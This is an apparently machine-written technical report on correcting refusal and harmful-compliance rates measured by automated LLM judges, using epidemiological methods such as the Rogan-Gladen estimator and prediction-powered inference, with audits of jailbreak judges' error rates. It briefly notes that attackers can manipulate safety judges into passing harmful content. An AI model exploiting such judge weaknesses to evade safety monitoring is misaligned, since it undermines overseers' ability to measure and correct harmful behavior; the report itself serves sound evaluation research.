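# Correcting AI behavior rate estimates for misclassification by automated judges

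## How a judge's mistakes distort a measured behavior rate

A behavior rate is the share of a language model's answers that show some behavior, such as refusing a request or helping with a harmful one. AI companies publish these rates when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models or to check whether a round of safety training worked. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow and expensive, so evaluators usually have a second model, the judge, label each answer as showing the behavior or not. The judge makes mistakes that don't average out as the evaluation grows, so the share of answers it labels as showing the behavior can be far from the true rate even when the reported error bars are tiny.

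Epidemiologists faced this problem decades ago. A blood test for an infection misses some cases and wrongly flags some uninfected people, so the share of a town's residents who test positive is not the share who are infected. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), called the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is and showed how to correct it. Much of the vocabulary for AI judges comes from epidemiology.

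### From prompts to a percentage

An evaluator starts with a set of prompts, such as a few hundred requests for dangerous help. The model under study answers each prompt, often several times, because its output is partly random and it may refuse on one try and comply on the next. The judge labels each answer, called a completion, yes or no, and the evaluator calculates the fraction labeled yes.

The judge's instructions can be very short. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of language models, gives its judge the user's prompt and the model's response and asks for exactly one of three labels: refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. Each label is then treated as a yes-or-no question with its own rate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a Claude grader to score refusals and two other properties in a test of political even-handedness built from 1,350 pairs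 of prompts.

Papers use some terms differently, so this report defines them here. The *behavior rate* is the share of a model's completions, over a stated set of prompts, that truly show the behavior. A *flagged* completion is one that the judge labels as showing it. The *apparent rate* is the share of completions the judge flags, before any correction. In practice, people decide whether a completion truly shows the behavior. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that human raters agree, or settle their disagreements by a fixed protocol, and treat the result as the truth. People also disagree about what counts as a refusal, for example, but every correction needs an assumption like this one. The *labelled subset*, which several papers call the calibration set, consists of the completions that have both a human label and a judge label.

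A flag from the judge counts as the positive result throughout, whether the behavior is good or bad. Lee and colleagues instead treat a "correct" answer as positive. The algebra is the same, but readers comparing papers need to check which error each one calls a false positive.

In an evaluation, the statistical unit of sampling is the prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions that somebody might have asked. On that view, a refusal rate describes how often a model refuses requests of a certain kind, and the two hundred prompts on the list are a sample of those requests. The completions from one prompt, or from several rewordings of it, form a *cluster*. Their results tend to be correlated, so a second completion from an old prompt usually adds less information than a first completion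 from a new one.

### What the judge's count adds up to

The worked examples from here on use an invented evaluation with 200 prompts and 12 completions per prompt. People label 2 completions for each prompt, which gives a labelled subset of 400. The remaining 2,000 completions, 10 per prompt, have only a judge label. The behavior being measured is harmful compliance, and the model's true rate is 5% of completions.

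The judge's *sensitivity* is the probability that it flags a completion that shows the behavior, here 0.80. Its *specificity* is the probability that it does not flag a completion that lacks the behavior, here 0.95.

Of the 2,000 completions without human labels, 100 show the behavior and 1,900 do not. The judge flags 80 of the 100, plus 5% of the 1,900, which is 95. That makes 175 flagged completions, or 8.75%, when the true rate is 5%. More than half of the flags are false positives, even though the judge classifies 95% of the harmless completions correctly, because harmless completions are so much more common.

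In general, flagged completions come from two sources, and the apparent rate is on average their sum:

**apparent rate = sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)**

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, and Lee and colleagues both build on this misclassification equation. It is an application of the law of total probability, so it holds for any judge on any set of completions, as long as the two error rates are the ones that apply to those completions. This condition becomes the main point of dispute when someone measures the judge's errors on one model and applies them to another.

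Collecting the terms that contain the rate gives a more useful form:

**apparent rate = (1 − specificity) + J × rate**

where J is *Youden's J*, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge no better than chance has a J of 0, and then the true rate drops out of the equation altogether: the judge flags the same share of completions whatever the model does. In the example J is 0.75. So the apparent rate is a straight line with a floor of 5%, which is what the judge would report for a model that never misbehaves at all, and from there it climbs only three quarters of a point for each point of real misbehavior.

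That slope shrinks the measured difference between models. Suppose a second model complies with harmful requests 9% of the time, and the judge makes errors at the same rates on both models. The judge reports 8.75% for the first model and 11.75% for the second, a gap of 3 points when the real gap is 4. The ranking is still correct, but if the judge's error rates differ between the models, the ranking can be wrong too.

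### Which way the error goes

Subtracting the true rate from both sides shows the size and direction of the error:

**apparent rate − rate = (1 − specificity) − (2 − sensitivity − specificity) × rate**

At a rate of zero only false alarms are possible, and the apparent rate is too high. At a rate of 100% only misses are possible, and it is too low. Somewhere between the two the errors offset each other, and setting the right-hand side to zero finds the place:

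**crossing point = (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity)**

For the judge in the example, this rate is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. The judge overstates the behavior rate when the true rate is below 20% and understates it when the true rate is above 20%. The table also gives the *precision*, the share of flagged completions that truly show the behavior.

| True rate | Apparent rate | Error, in points | Precision |
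|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | +5.0 | 0% |
| 1% | 5.75% | +4.75 | 14% |
| 5% | 8.75% | +3.75 | 46% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 0 | 80% |
| 50% | 42.5% | −7.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 72.5% | −17.5 | 99% |

In the 20% row, the judge's total is right only because its two kinds of mistake are equally common. It misses the behavior in 4% of all completions and wrongly flags another 4%, so it is wrong about 8% of them. An evaluator who checked only whether the judge's total matched the human total on an earlier set of prompts could mistake a poor judge for a good one, and discover the problem only when testing a model with a different rate.

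The crossing point depends heavily on which error the judge makes more often. Lee and colleagues use a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which puts the crossing point at 75%. Nearly every rate an evaluator is likely to encounter falls below that point. Safety evaluations tend to involve low rates anyway, because the behaviors people most want to count are supposed to be rare. Anthropic reports in its July 2026 results that Claude Opus 5, without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds), refused 0.09% of benign requests. Any grader that mistook one acceptable answer in a thousand for a refusal would produce a rate about that high even if the model never refused.

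Precision depends on the behavior rate as well as the judge, so it misleads people who treat it as a property of the judge alone. It goes from 14% to 99% down the table, even though the judge stays the same. The same arithmetic applies to medical tests. *Modelling the probability and impact of false‐positive serology for Borrelia burgdorferi* considers a blood test for past infection in horses, with a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 78%. In southern Belgium, where 11% of horses truly carry the antibodies, more than two thirds of the positive results are false. In the European populations with the highest reported rates, 32% are false. Precision is often the easiest figure to measure, since one only has to reread what the judge flagged, but a figure measured on one model is a poor guide to the flags on a model that misbehaves more or less often.

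The same mistakes that overstate a low rate of harm understate a high rate of safety. If the evaluator in the example publishes the share of *harmless* completions, the true figure is 95% but the judge's figure is 91.25%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also reports the harmless share, which was 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73, for responses to harmful single-turn requests without a system prompt. The company describes the grading as "deliberately conservative" and says that many responses which actively discouraged drug use still failed because they contained procedural detail. Whether those failures are false alarms depends partly on what the rate is meant to measure. The grading is correct if the rubric forbids procedural detail, but as a measure of how many responses gave no real help to somebody doing harm, the reported rate is probably too low, and the margin of 0.73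 does not cover the difference.

### Why more completions do not help

An estimate can be wrong because of variance, bias, or both. *Variance* is how much the estimate would change from one sample of prompts and completions to another. *Bias* is the difference between the true rate and the average estimate over many samples. A larger sample reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged, because the same judge labels each new completion.

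The usual error bar measures only variance. For 175 flags in 2,000 completions, the standard formula, √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a standard error of 0.63 points and a 95% interval from about 7.5% to 10.0%. The true rate, 5%, is nearly six standard errors below the estimate. With ten times as many completions, the interval would tighten to roughly 8.4% to 9.1%, which is if anything more misleading because it narrows around 8.75% instead of the true rate.

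The example is typical of such intervals. Lee and colleagues simulated evaluations of 1,000 responses with their 0.9 and 0.7 judge at 21 true rates between 0 and 1, repeating each simulation 10,000 times. A 95% interval should contain the true rate in about 95% of repetitions. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few true rates.

A survey from the coronavirus pandemic shows the same thing with a larger sample than most AI evaluations have. Researchers in Andorra tested 70,389 people for antibodies and found 6,816 positive, or 9.7%, with an interval from 9.5% to 9.9%. An earlier validation of the test, on 48 infected and 48 uninfected people, had estimated its sensitivity at 92% and its specificity at 100%. Habibzadeh, Habibzadeh and Yadollahie (2022), in *The apparent prevalence, the true prevalence*, redid the calculation with those figures and got 10.5%, outside the published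 interval. (With no false alarms, the crossing point is at zero, so this test could only understate the rate.) Their corrected interval runs from 8.2% to 12.9%, about twelve times as wide as the original, because the validation study included only 96 people. If they had treated the sensitivity and specificity as exactly known, the interval would have been 10.3% to 10.8%, too narrow by almost as much as the original.

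AI evaluations report intervals that account only for sampling error. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* gives a harmful compliance rate of 4.22%, plus or minus 0.11, for the model Airavata-7B on ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about demographic groups. That margin is roughly what sampling error alone would produce with 130,000 independent responses, so it makes no allowance for the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one in a hundred harmless responses, that would add nearly one percentage point to the rate, about nine times the reported margin.

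### Completions from one prompt are not independent

The interval from 7.5% to 10.0% also gets the variance wrong, because it is calculated as if the 2,000 completions were separate draws, when the evaluator drew only 200 prompts.

How much this matters depends on how alike the completions within a prompt are. Two models might both comply with harmful requests 5% of the time, but one has a 5% chance of complying on every prompt, while the other always complies on 10 of the 200 prompts and never on the rest. Each completion from the first model adds new evidence, but after the second model's first completion on a prompt, the other eleven add none. The *intraclass correlation* measures this similarity. It is 0 when completions within a prompt are no more alike than any others and 1 when they are identical.

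Survey statisticians convert that number into a *design effect*, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. With m completions in each cluster it is

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation**

and dividing the number of completions by it gives an effective sample size, the number of truly independent completions that would be equally informative. The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, carries it over to model evaluation, next to a warning from Miller that a standard error pooled over every answer to every question is wrong because repeated answers to a question are not independent draws. Miller's remedy is to average within each question first and compute the error from those averages.

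In the example there are 10 judge-only completions per prompt. If the judge's flags have an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the 2,000 completions are equivalent to about 1,050 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5 and they are equivalent to about 360. The interval then runs from about 5.9% to 11.6%, which still excludes the true rate of 5%. The interval becomes wide enough to include 5% only when the correlation is near 1, where the 2,000 completions provide no more information than 200 independent ones, one per prompt. Adjusting the standard error for this correlation is useful, but it does not correct the judge's bias.

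### The rival corrections

Anything that removes the bias has to bring in information about the judge's mistakes, and in practice that means the labelled subset. In the example it turns out exactly as the true rates predict, which a real one would not:

| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: shows the behavior | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Human: lacks the behavior | 19 | 361 | 380 |
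| Total | 35 | 365 | 400 |

The simplest response is to discard the judge's labels and report the rate from the human labels, which is 20 in 400, or 5%, with an interval of about 2.9% to 7.1% if one ignores clustering. A more complex method is worth using only if it improves on this estimate.

The *Rogan-Gladen estimator* takes the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the table and solves the misclassification equation for the true rate. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) takes the judge's average over the many completions and subtracts its average error on the labelled subset, without estimating the two error rates separately. A refinement, *PPI++*, weights the judge's labels to minimize the variance of the estimate, so a bad judge has little influence. Other methods model the behavior rate and both error rates jointly, using prior knowledge to stabilize the estimate or giving bounds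 where the data cannot determine a single value.

On the counts above, the Rogan-Gladen estimator and both forms of PPI return exactly 5%, but they differ in the assumptions they require and in how wide a valid interval must be. Lee and colleagues favor inverting the error rates because those can stay fixed while the behavior rate changes, so an evaluator could label one set of completions and reuse it. Fiedler finds that a judge's error rates can differ enough between models for such reuse to reverse the sign of a comparison. It is also unclear how many human labels a judge saves, since the sensitivity estimate in the example rests on just 20 completions and a rarer behavior would leave fewer, or whether 400 labels spread over 200 prompts provide as much information as 400 independent ones.

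## How often judges of refusal and harmful compliance are wrong

The judge in the running example catches 80% of harmful completions and correctly passes 95% of harmless ones. Those numbers are invented, and real judges' error rates vary widely. Researchers measure them with audits, in which people label completions that the judge has also labeled and count the disagreements. Some audited judges miss nearly all harmful completions, while others miss almost none but flag one harmless answer in six. Correcting a rate usually requires both error rates, but many audits report only overall agreement or precision, so several figures below had to be calculated from the published counts.

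### Judges that miss harm

The measured rate for the same set of completions can vary widely depending on the judge. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four judges on 596 completions from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. Three people had labeled each completion, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, a model trained only for this task. The other three were small general-purpose chat models given a short instruction to answer yes or no.

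The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a sensitivity (called recall in Gao and most machine learning papers) of 0.974. The prompted chat models had similar or better precision, from 0.81 to 0.94, but their sensitivities were only 0.65, 0.17 and 0.06, which means the weakest missed 94% of the harmful completions.

Gao does not report specificity, but the counts imply it. One chat model correctly flagged 47 completions at a recall of 0.174, which means people had labeled about 270 of the 596 completions as harmful, or 45%. The classifier then must have flagged about 263 of those 270 and 52 of the 326 harmless ones, for a specificity of 0.84. Compared with the human-labeled rate of 45%, the classifier would give a harmful compliance rate of 53%, and the three chat models would give estimates of 36%, 8% and 3%.

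Nearly half the completions in this set are harmful, which raises the classifier's precision. If the classifier had the same error rates on a model that complies 5% of the time, only about a quarter of the completions it flagged would actually be harmful.

The chat models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so a sensitivity of 0.06 is weak evidence about the best judges available now. Instructions alone make a large difference. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six published ways of grading jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Five ran on the same underlying model, so the differences among those five come from the grading procedure.

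One of Mu's two test sets has 330 completions, none of them an outright refusal, and people had labeled 73 of them successful jailbreaks. Mu's percentages imply that JADES, a procedure that splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, missed 6 of the 73 and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 257. The JailbreakBench prompt, which asks for a single overall verdict, missed 18 and wrongly flagged 30. Its accuracy was 85.5%, but calling every completion a failed jailbreak would score 78%.

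A judge can often agree with a reference judge even if it never detects harmful compliance. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judges label responses as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. On one set of 900 responses, Llama-3.1-8B never used the compliance label, while the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used it 128 times. The two models still agreed on 78% of the responses because most were plain refusals. A judge that labeled every response a refusal would have agreed with Gemini on 72%.

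Llama labeled 96 of the 128 as evasion and 32 as refusal. Two other small judges, gemma-2-9b and Qwen3-8B, labeled only 5 and 42 of them as compliance. The rubric describes evasion partly by its style, such as fiction or a general overview, and the small models seem to judge by style even when the harmful content is present. On another set of 900 responses, the eight judges' compliance rates ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, while the share they did *not* label as refusals ranged only from 38% to 61%. Bin Safi's check for this failure, which needs no human labels, is to print how often the judge used each label and look into any label it almost never used.

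These figures measure disagreement with another model, Gemini, which also makes errors. Bin Safi also had people label about a hundred responses from each of the two sets. Weighted to the full sets, compliance was 27.1% and 28.2% by their labels, and 16.5% and 14.9% by Gemini's labels on the same samples. Gemini probably misses harm too, but some of the gap comes from the people's looser instructions. They counted a request as answered even if the answer was brief or common knowledge, whereas the judges' prompt required "actionable, specific" information.

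Claude Opus 5 came closer to the human totals, with 25.4% and 23.2%, but it agreed with the human labels only 56% and 50% of the time on responses that Gemini had called evasive. A total can be nearly right because the mistakes offset each other, as with the judge at its crossing point.

### Judges that raise false alarms

Other audits find the opposite problem, with judges flagging safe responses as unsafe. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense for models that accept spoken requests, and checks its judge against annotators' labels on 500 responses from five such models, with and without the defense. The annotators did not know which model had produced a response, whether the defense was on, or what the judge had decided. The judge wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 responses they labeled safe and missed 3 of the 186 they labeled unsafe.

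The paper gives the judge's false negative rate as 3 in 500, but the relevant share is 3 of the 186 unsafe responses, or 1.6%, which is still very low. In all 43 false alarms, the model refused and then said something harmless about the topic, such as why the request was dangerous or what legal alternatives existed. The judge seems to have flagged these responses because of their topic.

The judge wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe responses, a false alarm rate of 14%, but that rate can't hold for every set of responses. In the same paper, the judge flagged only 2.88% of one undefended model's responses to a different set of spoken requests. A judge that flagged 14% of all harmless responses could hardly have flagged so few. Presumably the model mostly gave short refusals there, which are easy to grade. A judge's specificity depends on what share of the harmless responses are hard to grade, so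 an audit that oversamples hard cases underestimates the judge's specificity in ordinary use.

The same thing can happen between two conditions of one experiment. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studied AI agents that keep a memory of earlier work. A human annotator checked Claude Sonnet 3.5's verdicts on 855 tasks, each answered once with an empty memory and once with a full one. The judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe responses with an empty memory and 112 of 678 with a full one. It missed 4 of 83 unsafe responses with an empty memory and 2 of 177 with a full one. Memory raised the rate of unsafe responses by 20 percentage points according to the judge's verdicts but by 11 according to the annotator's labels, so the judge's unequal error rates nearly doubled the apparent effect.

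After auditing a judge, authors often call their published rates an upper or a lower bound. Whether that is right depends on the behavior rate as well as the judge. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports an audit of 270 responses in which the judge missed 26 unsafe ones, and it concludes that its attack success rates are "conservative lower bounds". It reports a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%, but both are shares of all 270 responses. Its reported precision of 94.4% implies that people labeled about 195 responses unsafe and 75 safe. The judge therefore missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

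If a judge misses unsafe responses at the same rate as it wrongly flags safe ones, its errors cancel out when 50% of responses are unsafe, and it understates harm above that point. The judge understated harm in this audit because 72% of the responses were unsafe. If it made errors at the same rates on a model that complied 20% of the time, it would overstate harm, and the supposed lower bound would be higher than the true rate.

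| Judge and audit | Completions | Human rate | Apparent rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (Gao) | 596 | 45% | 53% | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted (Gao) | 596 | 45% | 36% | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted (Gao) | 596 | 45% | 8% | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted (Gao) | 596 | 45% | 3% | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| JADES (Mu) | 330 | 22% | 23% | 0.92 | 0.96 |
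| JailbreakBench prompt (Mu) | 330 | 22% | 26% | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B (Lin and colleagues) | 500 | 37% | 45% | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, empty memory (*Remembering More, Risking More*) | 855 | 10% | 13% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, full memory (*Remembering More, Risking More*) | 855 | 21% | 34% | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 72% | 66% | 0.87 | 0.87 |

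Most of these specificities are lower than the 0.95 in the running example, and specificity matters most when the behavior is rare. The human rates in the table are also much higher than they would be for a well-behaved model, because researchers tend to build audit sets that contain plenty of harmful content. All the figures apply only if nobody was trying to fool the judge, and Gao shows that people can manipulate judges into passing harmful content.

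### The coin-flip result

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) reports a larger audit than any of these, with worse results. It concludes that judges perform on average only slightly better than a coin flip in tests where somebody is attacking the model.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and gave them to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, both as plain requests and with four published attack methods. StrongREJECT, a judge fine-tuned to score responses for harmfulness from 0 to 1, screened the output, and only responses that scored above 0.5 went to human labelers. The researchers labeled 2,370 responses themselves, and paid labelers who had passed a ten-example quiz labeled another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. Labelers used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or higher counted as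 harmful. When the researchers rechecked 90 labeling assignments, they agreed on whether responses were harmful in 95% of cases.

Schwinn and colleagues then compared the human labels with the verdicts of four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier from Gao's audit. For the main comparison, they balanced the data so that half the responses for each pair of model and attack were harmful and half were harmless. That left 2,746 responses, on which guessing would score 50%.

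The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the target model and the topic, and these factors interacted. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's. Overall, responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge. Some categories of harm were also harder than others, and individual requests differed so much in difficulty that keeping only the 41 easiest raised the judges' average accuracy from 57% to 70%.

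Moving the judges' thresholds did not help much. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. For one judge on Llama's responses, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

An evaluator without human labels can't rely on agreement among judges as a sign that they are right, because judges can share the same mistakes. Agreement can be measured as 1 minus the binary entropy of the share of judges that flag a response, which gives 1 when the judges are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% were right only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, their accuracy on these responses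 should have been close to their overall accuracy. A majority vote among such judges mostly repeats their shared mistakes.

The coin-flip headline is harder to accept because the data contains only responses that the screening judge flagged. A fifth judge that copied the screening judge's every decision would flag all 2,746 responses. Half of them are harmless, so it would score exactly 50%, however good the screening judge was. The judge in the running example classifies 94% of all completions correctly, and a copy of it would still score 50% on balanced data that the original had screened.

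The screening removed every harmful response that the first judge missed and every harmless response that it correctly passed, which in most evaluations is the great majority of responses. Nobody can estimate a judge's sensitivity or specificity in ordinary use from what remains. Letting a judge's verdicts decide what people label can save effort, but people also need to label some of the unflagged completions. The poor threshold-free scores are harder to attribute to the screening. Among responses that one judge had flagged, the others could barely distinguish real harm from false alarms, which suggests that a second judge would do little to correct the first judge's flags.

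The data do measure the screening judge's precision. Of the 6,642 responses it flagged, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, so only 22% of the flags were right. The paper gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, the reverse of what its counts imply. The counts fit the rest of the paper better, because it also reports fewer responses at each step up the five-point scale, so the top three levels could not hold 78% of them.

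That figure depends on the attacks as well as the judge. One method made up to 10,000 attempts per request, nearly all of which failed, and even a judge that rarely errs will produce many false alarms over thousands of failures. Evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts. At the running example's specificity of 0.95, the judge has a 40% chance of flagging at least one of ten independent harmless completions.

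### Multiplying by precision

Schwinn and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the apparent success rate by the judge's precision. In one of their comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate has the lowest after the correction. Gao recommends reporting the same correction. It's popular because people only have to read the flagged completions.

The multiplication removes the false alarms but does nothing about the misses:

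**apparent rate × precision = sensitivity × rate**

Both sides equal the share of all completions that are harmful *and* flagged. In the running example, 8.75% × 46% gives 4%, but the true rate is 5%. The estimate is one percentage point too low because, of the 2,000 completions, 20 were harmful but not flagged. Dividing by the judge's sensitivity, 0.80, would correct the estimate to 5%, but an evaluator who has labeled only flagged completions doesn't know the sensitivity.

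Multiplying a judge's estimate by its precision can only lower the estimate, so this correction makes the error worse whenever the judge already understates the rate. In Gao's audit, it lowers the HarmBench classifier's estimate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%, because the classifier misses little. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, it lowers the estimate from 8.4% to 7.9%, slightly further from 45%. Gao acknowledges that the correction does not repair low recall.

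Because precision changes with the behavior rate, it also has to be measured on the model under study. For the earlier model that complies 9% of the time, multiplying the apparent rate by its own precision of 61% gives 7.2%, while using the first model's 46% would give 5.4%. The product is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true rate only when the precision comes from the same model; otherwise it may be too low or too high.

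### What counts as a mistake

All of these figures treat the human label as correct, but people disagree with each other too. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Bin Safi's annotators reached 0.80 on one set of responses and 0.70 on the other. For one of the datasets Mu used, the reported agreement was 0.82 on a similar measure.

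*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) may help explain such numbers. Two of its authors labeled 240 responses as safe, harmful or ambiguous, then reconciled their differences. Only 132 were clearly safe or clearly harmful. On those, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (about 78%) and Llama-Guard 102 times (about 77%). The authors had deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so ordinary evaluations should have fewer ambiguous cases. Evaluators still have to decide how to count the ambiguous cases, which these accuracy figures exclude.

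Some of the disagreement is about what the rate should measure. Schwinn and colleagues told labelers to judge whether the model was trying to comply, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. Other rubrics are based on whether the response contains specific and convincing information, or whether the person got what they asked for. If the rubric required usable content, some of the 1,437 harmful responses would count as harmless, and the screening judge's precision would probably fall below 22% even though the judge hadn't changed.

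A refusal rate can depend heavily on how a few kinds of borderline response are classified. For example, if a user asks how to steal card data and the model explains how to protect it, the reply could be labeled a refusal or an evasion. Bin Safi had Claude Opus 5 label 900 responses, then settled this question and two others. The share of responses not counted as refusals rose from 42.3% to 58.7%, with the card-data ruling alone adding 8.9 points. The compliance rate barely changed, from 21.8% to 22.0%, because nobody thought those replies gave the harmful help requested. Evaluators who publish a refusal rate therefore need to publish the rubric with it.

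Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that some disagreement is not error at all. When the criteria allow more than one reading, a careful rater may find both "harmful" and "harmless" reasonable. Most labeling tasks force the rater to pick one, and people and language models may pick differently. The paper's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), models a rater's recorded answer in three stages: the set of answers the rater would find reasonable after careful thought, slips of attention, and the choice of one answer from the set. Without the slips, a yes-or-no question gives

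**share labeled harmful = share clearly harmful + t × share open to both readings**

where t is the probability that a rater who finds both answers reasonable picks "harmful".

Suppose 4% of completions are clearly harmful and another 10% could reasonably be labeled either way. People label 30% of the ambiguous completions harmful, while the judge labels 90% of them harmful. The overall harmful rate is then 7% by the human labels and 13% by the judge's. A good correction will bring the 13% down to 7%. But 3 of those 7 percentage points come from how people label ambiguous completions, and you can't see this from forced-choice labels because they record only the final choice.

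Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. In the example, the evaluator could then report that 4% of completions are clearly harmful and 14% are harmful on at least one reasonable reading. The first version of their paper also describes counting a completion as positive only if a chosen proportion of raters would label it positive, and treats that proportion as a policy decision. With a cutoff of one half, none of the open cases count as harmful, so the rate is 4%. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating judges against forced-choice labels could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their own method selected.

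Despite these problems, the estimate corrected by prediction-powered inference has a clear meaning. It is the rate at which these raters, with these instructions, would label the model's completions harmful, and it should not be read as the rate of harm itself. The first version's claim that these problems call the method into question, because it relies on human ratings as the truth, therefore seems too strong.

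Ordinary annotator mistakes also bias the corrected estimate. Suppose the annotators in the running example, where 5% of completions are harmful, miss 10% of the harmful completions and wrongly mark 2% of the harmless ones. The misclassification equation applies to people as well as judges, so the annotators will label 0.90 × 5% + 0.02 × 95%, or 6.4%, of completions harmful. A correction that treats their labels as the truth will converge to 6.4% instead of 5%, however many labels it uses. If a behavior occurs in only one of every thousand completions, wrongly marking 2% of the others would produce about 20 false positives for every real case.

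Noisy labels also make the judge look worse than it is. Of the completions that these annotators mark as harmful, 30% are actually harmless, and the judge correctly labels most of those as harmless. If the annotators' errors are unrelated to the judge's, an audit would put the judge's sensitivity at 0.58 when it is actually 0.80. On the model that complies 9% of the time, the same audit would give 0.66. The measured sensitivity therefore changes between models even with the same judge and annotators, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure it once and reuse it.

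A majority vote of three annotators corrects much of this error when their mistakes are independent. The share of harmless completions marked harmful falls from 2% to about 0.1%, the share of harmful completions missed falls from 10% to 2.8%, and the share of all completions labeled harmful returns to almost exactly 5%. Voting can't help when all three annotators share a reading of the rubric that the evaluator didn't intend.

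## Inverting the judge's error rates: the Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who accepts the human labels as the truth can correct for the judge's errors, just as someone can correct the readings of a scale known to read two kilos heavy. Measuring the judge's two error rates on the labelled subset leaves the true behavior rate as the only unknown in the misclassification equation. Lee and colleagues argue for applying this method, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s, to AI judges.

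### Solving for the true rate

The apparent rate is a floor, 1 minus specificity, plus J times the true rate. Subtracting the floor and dividing by J recovers the true rate:

**rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / J**

In the running example, the judge flagged 175 of 2,000 completions, or 8.75%. On the labelled subset, its specificity was 361/380, or 0.95, and its sensitivity was 16/20, or 0.80, so J is 0.75. Subtracting the 5% false positive rate from 8.75% leaves 3.75%, and dividing that by 0.75 gives 5%, the true rate.

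The formula is named after Rogan and Gladen, although *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) credits them with popularizing it and also cites a 1970 paper by Levy and Kass. Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper set a minimum standard for calling something a test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that a test has to detect disease better than chance, which means that J must be above zero. When J is exactly zero, the formula divides by zero, and no other formula could do better with the same judge.

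The formula does not depend on how common the behavior is in the labelled subset. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend it when the behavior's rate in that subset differs from its rate in the completions under study, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both.

The method also extends to judges with more than two labels. The evaluator estimates how often the judge gives each label for each true label, arranges these rates in a confusion matrix, and inverts the matrix. A judge that sorts completions into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance has six error rates to estimate instead of two. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that scored 1,000 papers on a six-step scale and favored the middle scores. The true number of "weak accept" papers was 250, but the judge gave that score to 312 on average. The correction, based on 200 labelled papers, reduced the average estimate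 to 265 but increased the standard error about fivefold.

### Three sources of uncertainty

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, each with its own sampling error: the apparent rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. The delta method combines them. It replaces the formula with its slope in each input, so that if a small change in an input moves the result k times as far, that input's variance counts k² times. Write r for the corrected rate, p for the apparent rate, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. The slopes are then

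- 1/J for the apparent rate,
- (1 − r)/J for specificity,
- −r/J for sensitivity.

With n completions that only the judge has labeled, m₀ human-labeled completions that lack the behavior and m₁ that show it, squaring the slopes and adding up gives

**variance of r = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²**

The running example has 2,000 judge-only completions, 380 labelled ones without the behavior and 20 with it.

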